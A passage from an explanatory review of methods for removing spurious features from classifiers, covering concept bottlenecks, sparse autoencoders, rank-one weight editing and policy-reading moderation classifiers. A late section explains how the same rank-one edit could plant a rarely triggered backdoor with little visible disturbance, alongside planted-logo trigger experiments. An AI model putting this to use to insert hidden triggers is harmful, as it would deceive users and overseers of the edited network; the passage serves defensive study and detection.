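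However, the gains are uneven. The 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, and reweighting without altered images did slightly better, at 55.6%. On Waterbirds, even the 79.4% is well below the 91% to 93% that GroupDRO and last-layer retraining reached with group labels, although those tests used other networks. Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with the language model GPT-3.5. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

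*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids retraining by estimating the weights a model would have if it were retrained without a given concept. This saves computation, but it approximates ordinary retraining, which allowed the model to rely on the background again on Waterbirds.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks the activity in one layer into a large number of features, of which only a few are active for any input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activity **x** as

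**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *fₙ***v**ₙ + **b** + **ε**

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is for the current input. **b** is the same for all inputs, and **ε** is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of **ε** plus a penalty that pushes most feature activities to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activity has dimensions.

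Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a person works out what each one represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. To switch off feature *i*, the developer subtracts *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ from the activity and runs the rest of the network on the result.

### The profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used such features to correct a classifier that had learned gender instead of profession. They trained it on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training data contained no female professors or male nurses, so reweighting the examples could not have corrected the classifier.

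Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much switching off each feature would change the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
2. Examine the texts that activate each feature and the words whose probability it changes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
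3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the answer gives no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
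|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training on biased data, SHIFT improved and nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests, further training on biased data had instead brought background concepts back. The results probably differed because SHIFT had removed most of the information about gender from the network's activity, so the classifier could not easily learn it again.

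Marks and colleagues also tried to judge individual neurons instead of features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for gender accuracy, switching them off raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

SHIFT is meant to work even when the user doesn't know the spurious signal in advance. In this experiment, though, the people who judged the features had also built the biased data set and knew that gender was correlated with profession in it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that switching off the right features can change what a classifier relies on, but weaker evidence that someone without that knowledge would pick the right ones.

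### Graffiti on freight cars

Researchers have found spurious features in image networks in much the same way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, and the researchers describe about 6,600 features by hand. To trace how a network classifies an image, they keep the three features in the last layer that most influence the class score, then the three in the layer before that most influence those, and so on back to the first layer. In one photograph, the network's "freight car" feature depended on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti.

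Graffiti is a spurious feature for the freight car class in ImageNet because it is common on freight cars but also appears on walls. The researchers traced one image from each of seven ImageNet classes with a known spurious feature and switched that feature off. They then measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images that contained only the spurious feature. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images in a class, reached 0.917.

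Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a weak check for collateral errors in the edited classes, because they make up only 7 of the 1,000 classes. If they accounted for the whole loss of 0.1 points, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 14 points. Earlier research had already identified the spurious features, so the experiment shows more about removing them than discovering them.

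*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects the autoencoder features that are more active, on average, in images with the spurious feature than in images without it, then sets them to zero in one layer at a time. The selection is automatic, so the developer doesn't have to interpret the autoencoder features, but does need to know which images contain the spurious feature.

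### When a concept carries extra information

Removing "grass" from a concept bottleneck works only if the other concepts don't carry information about grass. Suppose every animal in the cow and camel photographs has a brown coat, and the model estimates "brown coat" at 0.99 when the animal stands on grass and 0.95 when it stands on sand. Both estimates are nearly right. But if the final layer gives "brown coat" a weight of 100, the difference of 0.04 changes the score by 4 points, so the classifier can still use the background after an expert deletes "grass" and "sand".

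This is concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the class. If *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's representation of a concept, *C*ᵢ its true value and *Y* the class, then leakage about the class means

I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 points.

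A developer can also test for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image and retraining. The concepts then contain no information about the class, so a model that uses only their meaning should do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the paper's proposed model passed this test, while an existing model type, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer takes continuous concept scores as input.

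*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding every concept to 0 or 1 as a remedy. This would stop the leak in the coat example, since 0.99 and 0.95 would both become 1. But the named concepts alone may not be enough to identify the class. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unnamed features.

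Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be harmless if training also penalises errors made when all the concepts have their true values. With this penalty, the larger model and the low-leakage model shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species. Without it, they shared only 2.0, while two low-leakage models with different seeds shared 4.5. This is good evidence that the larger model trained with the penalty uses named concepts in a similar way to the low-leakage model. However, its 500 unnamed features may still contain a shortcut, which an expert couldn't delete because it has no name.

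### When corrections make predictions worse

A penalty based on correcting every concept doesn't guarantee that correcting a few will help. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. One explanation is that the final layer had learned to combine estimated concepts, including their errors, with the unnamed features, so correcting only some concepts produced combinations that had not occurred in training.

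The 91.2% includes even minute increases in loss, so the harm is smaller than it suggests. The largest increase for each model averaged 0.0054. Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for any correction that raises the loss, which reduced that average to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. The harm was generally greater when the named concepts explained less about the species.

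Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, replied that a model can also reduce harm by responding less to every correction. They separate the two effects of corrections:

loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 0.50, and corrections cause 0.10 of harm and 0.30 of gain, so its final loss is 0.30. A second model starts at the same loss, but corrections cause only 0.02 of harm and 0.10 of gain, so its final loss is 0.42. The second model makes worse predictions after correction, even though its corrections cause a fifth of the harm.

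Lai and colleagues found this pattern in models that diagnose breast tumours from ultrasound images. In all 21 of their comparisons with the same starting predictions, training on the worst loss over possible corrections, instead of the average loss, reduced harm but lost more useful gain. On the bird data, the penalty from Verghese and colleagues reduced harm in all 80 concept sets, but the loss was also higher in every set, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before any correction. A developer who wants corrections to help should therefore compare the losses before and after them, not just count the harmful ones.

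### Uncertain labels and missing concepts

People don't always agree on which concepts are spurious. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's image concepts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of Post-hoc CBM's written concepts. The students saw only the words for these, and a word such as "green" may describe either a bird or the leaves behind it.

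It is also unclear how closely the features found by sparse autoencoders correspond to anything the network itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variation in the activity. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

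In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on image networks with different random seeds and matched their features by direction. Switching off a feature had nearly the same effect on the network's output as switching off its match for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network and settings. With random directions, the share was zero. Two developers could therefore give two features the same name and still get different results from removing them.

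A standard benchmark may not show which autoencoder to use. *SAEBench* (2025) includes an automated version of the profession experiment that selects which features to remove without a human judge. Its score is the gain in accuracy divided by the gain that a classifier trained on the right data would achieve. By this formula, SHIFT's 88.5% accuracy would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that when the benchmark removed 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoder was trained further, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better. This discredits the automated score but not the original experiment, because Marks and colleagues measured the corrected classifier's accuracy directly on balanced data.

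Some of what a network uses may not appear among the named features. Enouen and Galhotra had to add bird attributes to an existing list of concepts because nothing on it distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used left between 1% and 15% of the variation in a language model's activity unexplained. Removing that remainder from the model's main stream of activity severely disrupted its performance on grammar tests, so the remainder was not just noise. SHIFT leaves it in place, along with any shortcut it contains.

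## Rewriting a rule in the network's weights

A developer may want a network to treat one concept like another, for example to recognise vehicles on snowy roads as easily as on bare ones. Switching off a concept doesn't achieve this, but the developer can rewrite the weights of one layer so that the layer gives the same output for a snowy road as for an ordinary one. Bau, Liu and colleagues developed this kind of edit for networks that generate pictures in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), and Santurkar and colleagues adapted it to classifiers in 2021.

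### Deriving the edit

The weights of a layer form a matrix *W*. At each location in an image, the layer receives a list of feature activities, the key *k*, and multiplies it by *W* to produce a value, *v* = *Wk*. In an example from Bau and colleagues, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 2,304. Similar content in different pictures gives similar keys, so changing the value for the "snowy road" key changes how the network handles snowy roads in every picture.

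If all the keys were at right angles to each other, the developer could change one value without touching the others. Real keys overlap, because a layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions. Bau and colleagues therefore treat the trained weights as the best compromise over all the keys, which is the matrix that minimises

Σᵢ ‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖²

At the minimum, *WC* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ, where *C* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ. The matrix *C* records how often and how strongly features occur in the keys, alone and together. The edited matrix *W*′ should keep the same error as small as possible while giving one chosen key *k*∗ exactly the new value *v*∗. The usual method for minimising under such a condition (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term to the equation:

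*W*′*C* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Here Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the equation for *W* leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, and because *C* is symmetric,

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by *k*∗ and setting *W*′*k*∗ equal to *v*∗ gives

Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

The numerator is the change the developer wants. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, *C*⁻¹*k*∗, so the matrix has rank one. The layer in the example has about 1.18 million weights, but the edit has only 2,304 adjustable numbers, one for each row. This leaves much less room to overfit to a single example.

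Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, so the formula for Λ no longer holds. Bau and colleagues keep the direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗ and search for the best Λ by gradient descent. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) derives the same update for language models.

### What happens to the other keys

Suppose a layer has only two features, road and snow. Its stored keys are four copies of (1, 0), which is road without snow, and one copy of (0, 1), which is snow without road. *C* is then a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Let *W* be the identity matrix, so each key is its own value. The developer wants the key for a snowy road, (1, 1), to produce the value of a bare road, (1, 0).

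1. The direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is (1/4, 1/1), or (0.25, 1).
2. The denominator *k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
3. The wanted change *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).
4. Λ is therefore (0, −0.8).
5. The added matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (−0.2, −0.8), so *W*′ has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.2).

| Key | Copies stored | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy road (1, 1) | None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
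| Road without snow (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) |
| Snow without road (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |

The later layers now receive the same input for a snowy road as for a bare road. The output for the common key changes by only 0.2, while the output for the rare key loses four-fifths of its value. The total squared error over the five stored keys is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. An edit that ignored how common each key is would have changed both outputs by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1.25.

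So the edit preserves the network's behaviour on common inputs by allowing larger changes on rare ones. The later layers now receive only a fifth of the snow signal, which they may need to recognise a ski slope. A developer should therefore start by testing the edited network on pictures of snow without roads.

### Why restricting the direction matters

Bau and colleagues tested the method on a network that generates pictures of churches. In one experiment, they replaced domes with pointed spires, using an edit with ten directions instead of one. The edit correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 41% when they fine-tuned all the weights on the same examples. On a perceptual scale where 0 means no difference, the edit changed the rest of the picture by 0.02 and fine-tuning changed it by 0.36. Restricting the edit to one layer was not enough to protect the rest of the picture.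 When they optimised the same layer without restricting the directions, 81% of the dome pixels changed correctly, but the rest of the picture changed by 0.29.

Another experiment compared the edit with switching off units, the method described in the previous section. The church network had learned to produce watermarks like those on stock photographs, and 1,000 of its pictures contained 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 60 units most closely associated with watermarks left four watermarks at the bottom and started to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed all 90 with little change to the churches.

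### One snowy police van

To edit a classifier, Santurkar and colleagues need at least one exemplar, a pair of images in which the second is an altered copy of the first. For the snow edit, they took one ImageNet photograph of a police van and pasted a snow texture over the road. They ran both versions through VGG16 and recorded the keys, which are the inputs to the layer they wanted to edit, from the snowy version and the values, which are that layer's outputs, from the original. They then edited the layer's weights so that it mapped the keys to the values, without using the label "police van".

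They tested the edited network on real photographs of seven other classes on snowy roads, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, although the only exemplar was a police van with artificial snow. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not help.

Of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, 246 contain snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. This small loss is reassuring because the worked example suggests that such images are the most at risk. But the loss could be larger in a class such as "ski", and 246 images spread over many classes are too few to rule this out. Santurkar and colleagues warn against the edit if snow is essential for recognising some of the classes.

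Santurkar and colleagues' other demonstration concerned a spurious feature. CLIP classifies a mug or a vase as an iPod when a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" is attached to it, but classifies the same objects correctly when the paper is blank. They photographed six household objects with each kind of paper, then edited the network to treat the word like a blank area. One exemplar corrected every error, whether it was a photograph of a teapot with the handwritten label or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted on.

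Fine-tuning all the layers from the edited one onwards also corrected most of these errors, but it created new ones. The network associated the word "iPod" with teapots, the class in the fine-tuning example, and it recognised fewer ordinary iPods. If the only training example with the word "iPod" has the label "teapot", a network can reduce its loss by learning to predict "teapot" from the word. The edit avoids this problem because it specifies the representation of the word that later layers should receive, without naming a class.

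### Errors corrected in other classes

For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used their pipeline for repainting concepts in photographs, which made it possible to alter, say, every wheel in ImageNet to look wooden. They kept only images that the network had classified correctly before the alteration, and measured

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / (errors before the edit)

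If the network misclassifies 40 altered images before the edit and 30 after it, the edit has corrected 25% of the errors, net of any new ones. If it misclassifies 50 afterwards, the result is −25%. This measure doesn't cover unaltered images. To limit the loss of accuracy on those, Santurkar and colleagues rejected any settings that lowered overall test accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points.

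All the exemplars for an edit came from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels. Both editing and fine-tuning corrected many errors on other images of that class, including images with a different wood texture. In other classes with wooden wheels, such as scooters, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors even with three exemplars, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected. More exemplars generally helped editing in every class but helped fine-tuning only in the exemplars' own class.

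Santurkar and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the rank-one restriction, editing corrected far fewer errors in all classes, probably because the weights overfitted to the few exemplars. Using the keys and values from the whole image worked better than using only those from the altered wheel, because the unaltered regions constrain the edit to preserve what the layer already does.

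The edits need very little data, but the researchers used more to choose the layer and other settings for each one. They used 30% of the altered images, which included other classes. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison is fair. A developer with one exemplar and no validation images would have to reuse settings that worked elsewhere, as the researchers did for the snow and "iPod" edits.

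### New concepts and learned shortcuts

The snow edit teaches a network to handle something that was rare in its training data, while the "iPod" edit removes a shortcut the network had already learned. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that rank-one editing is better suited to removing learned shortcuts.

They argue that the key for an unfamiliar input may have a part that points away from all the stored keys. *C* contains no information about that part, so the edit can disturb other associations. They add that estimating the right key for an unfamiliar kind of image takes more examples, and that halving the permitted error quadruples the number needed. With a learned shortcut, by contrast, the training images include some with the spurious feature and some without it, so *C* covers both. The network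 also produces the right value already whenever the feature is absent.

The formula supports the first argument only in part. In Yang and colleagues' proof, the unfamiliar part is at right angles to every stored key, and a change in such a direction does not affect the stored values. Suppose the network in the worked example had never been trained on images of snow, so that the second entry of *C* was almost zero instead of 1. The edit would then leave the value for a bare road at (1, 0) and reduce the value for snow without road to almost (0, 0). It would therefore harm the network's handling of other unfamiliar inputs, such as ski slopes, and a developer would not notice this by testing on images like the training data.

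### Why accuracy on patched skin lesions should fall

Yang and colleagues tested their method on the skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. They cleaned ten patched photographs by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere, and used the patched and cleaned versions as exemplars. They compared accuracy on images with and without patches. In the table, "last layer" means they edited only the final convolutional layer, and "selected layers" means they chose where to edit as they went along.

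| Correction | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 points |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned images | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 points |
| Edit of the last layer, 10 cleaned images | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| Edit of selected layers, 10 cleaned images | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 points |

The best edit lowered accuracy on patched images from 87.5% to 62.5%. The developer wants this drop, even though most tests would count it as a failure and each newly misclassified image as a collateral error. The original network recognised about 61% of lesions without patches, which is roughly how well it could judge a lesion from the lesion itself. It did 26 points better on patched images because the patch revealed the answer. Once the patch no longer affects the output, the network has to rely on the lesion, and its accuracy should fall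 to about the level for images without patches.

A network could also get a small difference by getting worse at everything, so the first column matters as much as the last. The edit lowered the score on images without patches by only half a point, while fine-tuning on 20 images lowered it by 8.5 points. As in Rieger and colleagues' tests, the images included no malignant lesions with patches.

The method did even better on planted triggers. Yang and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had added a faint logo to some images and changed the labels to one target class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the logo switched the network's answer to the target class 99.94% of the time. An edit with one cleaned image reduced this to 1.34%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 93.7%. On ImageNet, a one-image edit reduced the rate from 87.2% to 1.6%, but overall accuracy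 fell from 69.1% to 66.8%. With 20 cleaned images, the rate was 0.1% and accuracy was 68.8%. In another test, on networks with triggers in several positions, an edit using a single example with the logo in the bottom right corner also cut the trigger's success rate elsewhere in the picture, from over 99% to between 9% and 10%.

On Waterbirds, the edit raised worst-group accuracy only modestly, from 62.9% to 69.2%. GroupDRO reached 63.6% in the same experiment but about 91% in other researchers' tests, so this comparison is weak evidence that editing is better than GroupDRO. The gain may be small because a background fills much of the picture and overlaps with many keys, whereas a logo or a patch is small and distinctive.

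### Choosing which layer to edit

Bau and colleagues chose layers by testing how well each one behaved like a memory of separate items. They generated small patches of a picture in isolation and compared them with same-sized patches of complete pictures. If the patches looked alike, neighbouring locations had little influence on each other, and the developer could edit one key without considering its surroundings. In the network that generated churches, this test favoured the middle layers.

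Santurkar and colleagues tried editing several layers and kept the one that worked best on validation images. In VGG16, edits to later layers corrected more errors, and the researchers used the last convolutional layer for both the snow edit and the "iPod" edit. ResNets have connections that carry activity around a block of layers, which could partly cancel an edit made inside the block. The researchers therefore edited only the last layer of each block and counted the bypass as part of that layer's output.

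Yang and colleagues found that the best layer varied with the data and the fault, so they choose it with attribution scores. They gradually change the corrupted image into the clean one and use integrated gradients to work out how much each feature in each layer contributes to the change in the output. In every layer, the contributions add up to the same total. If the network's confidence in the right class is 0.3 for the corrupted image and 0.9 for the clean one, the total is 0.6 everywhere, so it can't distinguish between layers. What differs is how much of the change an edit could reach. For layer *l*, they therefore calculate

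score = ‖*M*ˡ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ‖

where *M*ˡ contains the layer's attributions and *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is the direction in which a rank-one edit can move its weights. The method then works in a loop:

1. Calculate the score for every layer and pick the highest.
2. Edit that layer for a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure the remaining gap between the outputs for the clean and corrupted images, and the loss of overall accuracy.
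4. Keep the edited network if the loss is within a set budget, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

The budgets were fairly generous, at 3 percentage points for planted triggers, 5 for skin lesions and 7 for other spurious features. To check the scores, Yang and colleagues edited each layer separately in 12 networks and ranked the results. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets. This is a good result for networks with 8 to 16 candidate layers, but 12 networks are a small sample.

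### Where a fact is and where to change it

One way to rewrite a rule is to find the layer that holds it and edit that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact shows where to edit it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, completed correctly. The paper located each fact with causal tracing. For a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", this method adds random noise to the name, which in the paper's example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

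Hase and colleagues next used ROME, the rank-one edit for language models, to replace each fact with a false one. They tried nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, edit success and the tracing results had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13.

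The 94.7% may make the layer seem more important than it is. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible change in probability at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. More surprisingly, editing a layer could replace a fact even when causal tracing indicated that the layer carried little information about it. Hase and colleagues write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They suggest that information builds up over many layers and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute.

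They also tried tasks closer to what causal tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across four editing methods, the tracing results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that causal tracing can show where the network carries information without showing where a change would be most effective.

This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' results, because their score estimates how much the output would respond to the particular edit they are about to make, not just where the information is. The networks and tasks also differ, and neither study tested the other's method. The practical lesson for debugging a classifier is to compare layers by trial edits on validation images where possible. A successful edit is also poor evidence that the faulty rule was in the edited layer.

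### When a cue has spread through the network

Wang and Lu studied how long a correction can remain local. They took pairs of images that differed only in a cue, such as the background, and ran both through the same network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the image without the cue, then let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

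withdrawability = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose a photograph of a cow on grass gets a "cow" score of 5, and the same cow without the grass gets 1. If replacing the grass activity in an early layer lowers the score to 1.4, the withdrawability is (5 − 1.4)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 4.6, the withdrawability is 0.1. By the late layer, the grass has already influenced activity elsewhere in the network, so replacing the activity where the grass was makes little difference.

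Wang and Lu call this stage lock-in and define it as a withdrawability of at most 0.2 for three candidate layers in a row. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, between 86% and 93% of the image pairs reached it, typically about 60% of the way through the network, though the depth varied between images. In most pairs, the cue's effect on the activity began to spread beyond its original location before lock-in, and a local correction still worked in between.

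Their method, Evidence Reset, makes a correction during that interval. It changes the network's activity for each image and leaves the classifier's weights alone. A small selector network looks at the image and a mask of the cue, then picks a layer or decides not to intervene. A second small network fills in the masked activity from its surroundings, as if the cue had never been there. During training, the selector learns to prefer layers with a high value of

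(1 − locality) × withdrawability

where locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's original location. An early layer with a locality of 0.9 and a withdrawability of 0.95 scores only 0.095. A middle layer with values of 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.48, and a late one with 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.08. The selector would therefore learn to choose the middle layer.

| Correction | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
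|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the best single layer for all images | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Reset at the ideal layer for each image | 94.8% | 79.1% |

Evidence Reset's 93.8% on Waterbirds is higher than GroupDRO's 91.0% in the same tests, but Evidence Reset also uses more information. It needs a mask of the cue for every image it classifies. On Waterbirds, the masks came from the bird outlines supplied with the data. A developer without such outlines would need another program to find the background. The method also needs training images with the cue removed, and it applies only if removing the cue doesn't change the right answer.

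LEACE, a concept-erasure method, removed the cue from the activity at its location so thoroughly that a linear probe later in the network identified it only 50.9% of the time, about chance. Yet the predictions still differed from those for images without the cue. The remaining difference was 28% of the original, compared with 16% for Evidence Reset. A probe used to check a correction can therefore miss the effects of a feature that the network has already used.

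Among the image pairs that Evidence Reset should have corrected, it chose a layer more than two positions from the target in 7.5% of cases and made no correction in 4.1%. On UrbanCars, correcting only one cue noticeably increased reliance on the other in 11.8% of cases, the same problem that Li and colleagues found with GroupDRO.

Lock-in may be compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' success in the last convolutional layer, because a late weight edit could plausibly still work after a local change in activity has stopped working. Wang and Lu replace activity only where the cue was, whereas an edit to a layer's weights applies at every location, including those the cue has spread to. Santurkar and colleagues also got better results when they used the whole image instead of only the altered region. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

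Weight editing and Evidence Reset also differ in how a developer maintains the classifier. An edited network runs exactly as before and needs no mask. Evidence Reset adds two components to the classifier, which raised the time per image from 3.8 to 4.1 milliseconds on a ResNet-50. A developer can easily remove these components if they cause problems, but the original fault then returns. Undoing a weight edit requires a copy of the old weights or of the change, and damage can accumulate over many successive edits.

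### The same edit can plant a fault

Changing only the target value can turn an edit that stops a sticker from affecting a network's prediction into one that makes the sticker determine it. Santurkar and colleagues warn that attackers could use direct control over prediction rules to introduce vulnerabilities, for example by changing a model's behaviour for a particular demographic group. Hase and colleagues describe model editing as dual-use, because someone could use it to insert harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge into a language model.

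The formula also suggests that such a fault could be hard to notice. The total squared change to the stored values is

‖*v*∗ − *Wk*∗‖² / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

In the road and snow example, changing the value of the common key (1, 0) by a length of 1 causes a disturbance of 1/0.25 = 4, while the same change to the rare key (0, 1) causes a disturbance of only 1. An attacker who chose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary images would therefore disturb ordinary predictions very little. Yang and colleagues planted their faults through the training data instead, and their CIFAR-10 network still classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, even though the logo could change its answer almost every time.

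Someone who has the original weights can find a rank-one edit by subtracting them from the edited weights. Only one layer will differ, and every row of the difference will be a multiple of the same vector, which gives the direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗. They could then look for the images that produce the strongest response along that direction. Without the original weights, they would have to guess the trigger and test it.

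## Editing a written policy that a language model applies

Anyone who can write can change a written policy, whereas editing a network's weights requires a developer to choose a layer and build an exemplar. Online platforms already have such policies for content moderation, or deciding which posts break the rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Changing a sentence in such a policy takes a minute, but the change has no effect until the classifier follows the new text.

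### Three ways to connect a policy to a classifier

Suppose a video-game forum bans posts about cheating and later decides to allow posts that warn other players about cheats. The forum's next step depends on how its classifier uses the policy.

| Design | What the classifier uses | What a policy change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | Examples that people labelled under the policy | Relabelling the affected examples and retraining |
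| Training on generated examples | Examples that a language model wrote from the policy | Editing the policy, generating new examples and retraining |
| Reading the policy | The policy itself, together with each input | Editing the policy |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained on labels is never given the policy itself. People read the policy and label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns differences between the classes from those examples. This is implicit specification, even though somebody wrote an explicit policy first. To allow warnings, the forum has to find them among its old "cheating" examples and relabel them. If it misses most of them, the retrained classifier may still remove posts just for naming a cheat program.

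To use generated examples, the forum first adds a sentence about warnings to the policy. A language model then writes some warnings labeled "allowed" and some advertisements for cheats labeled "banned", and the forum retrains the classifier on them.

If the classifier takes the policy as input, the new sentence applies to the next post without retraining, but the model still has to determine what counts as a warning.

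### Turning a policy into training examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude language models and block dangerous content, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their policy, called a constitution, lists what Claude may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals. A language model writes examples of permitted and prohibited content, and the classifiers learn from them.

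The harmless examples matter as much as the dangerous ones. Both kinds of chemistry question share much of their vocabulary, so a classifier whose only chemistry examples were dangerous could learn the rule "if chemistry, then block". The homework questions serve the same purpose here as cows on sand did for the animal classifier.

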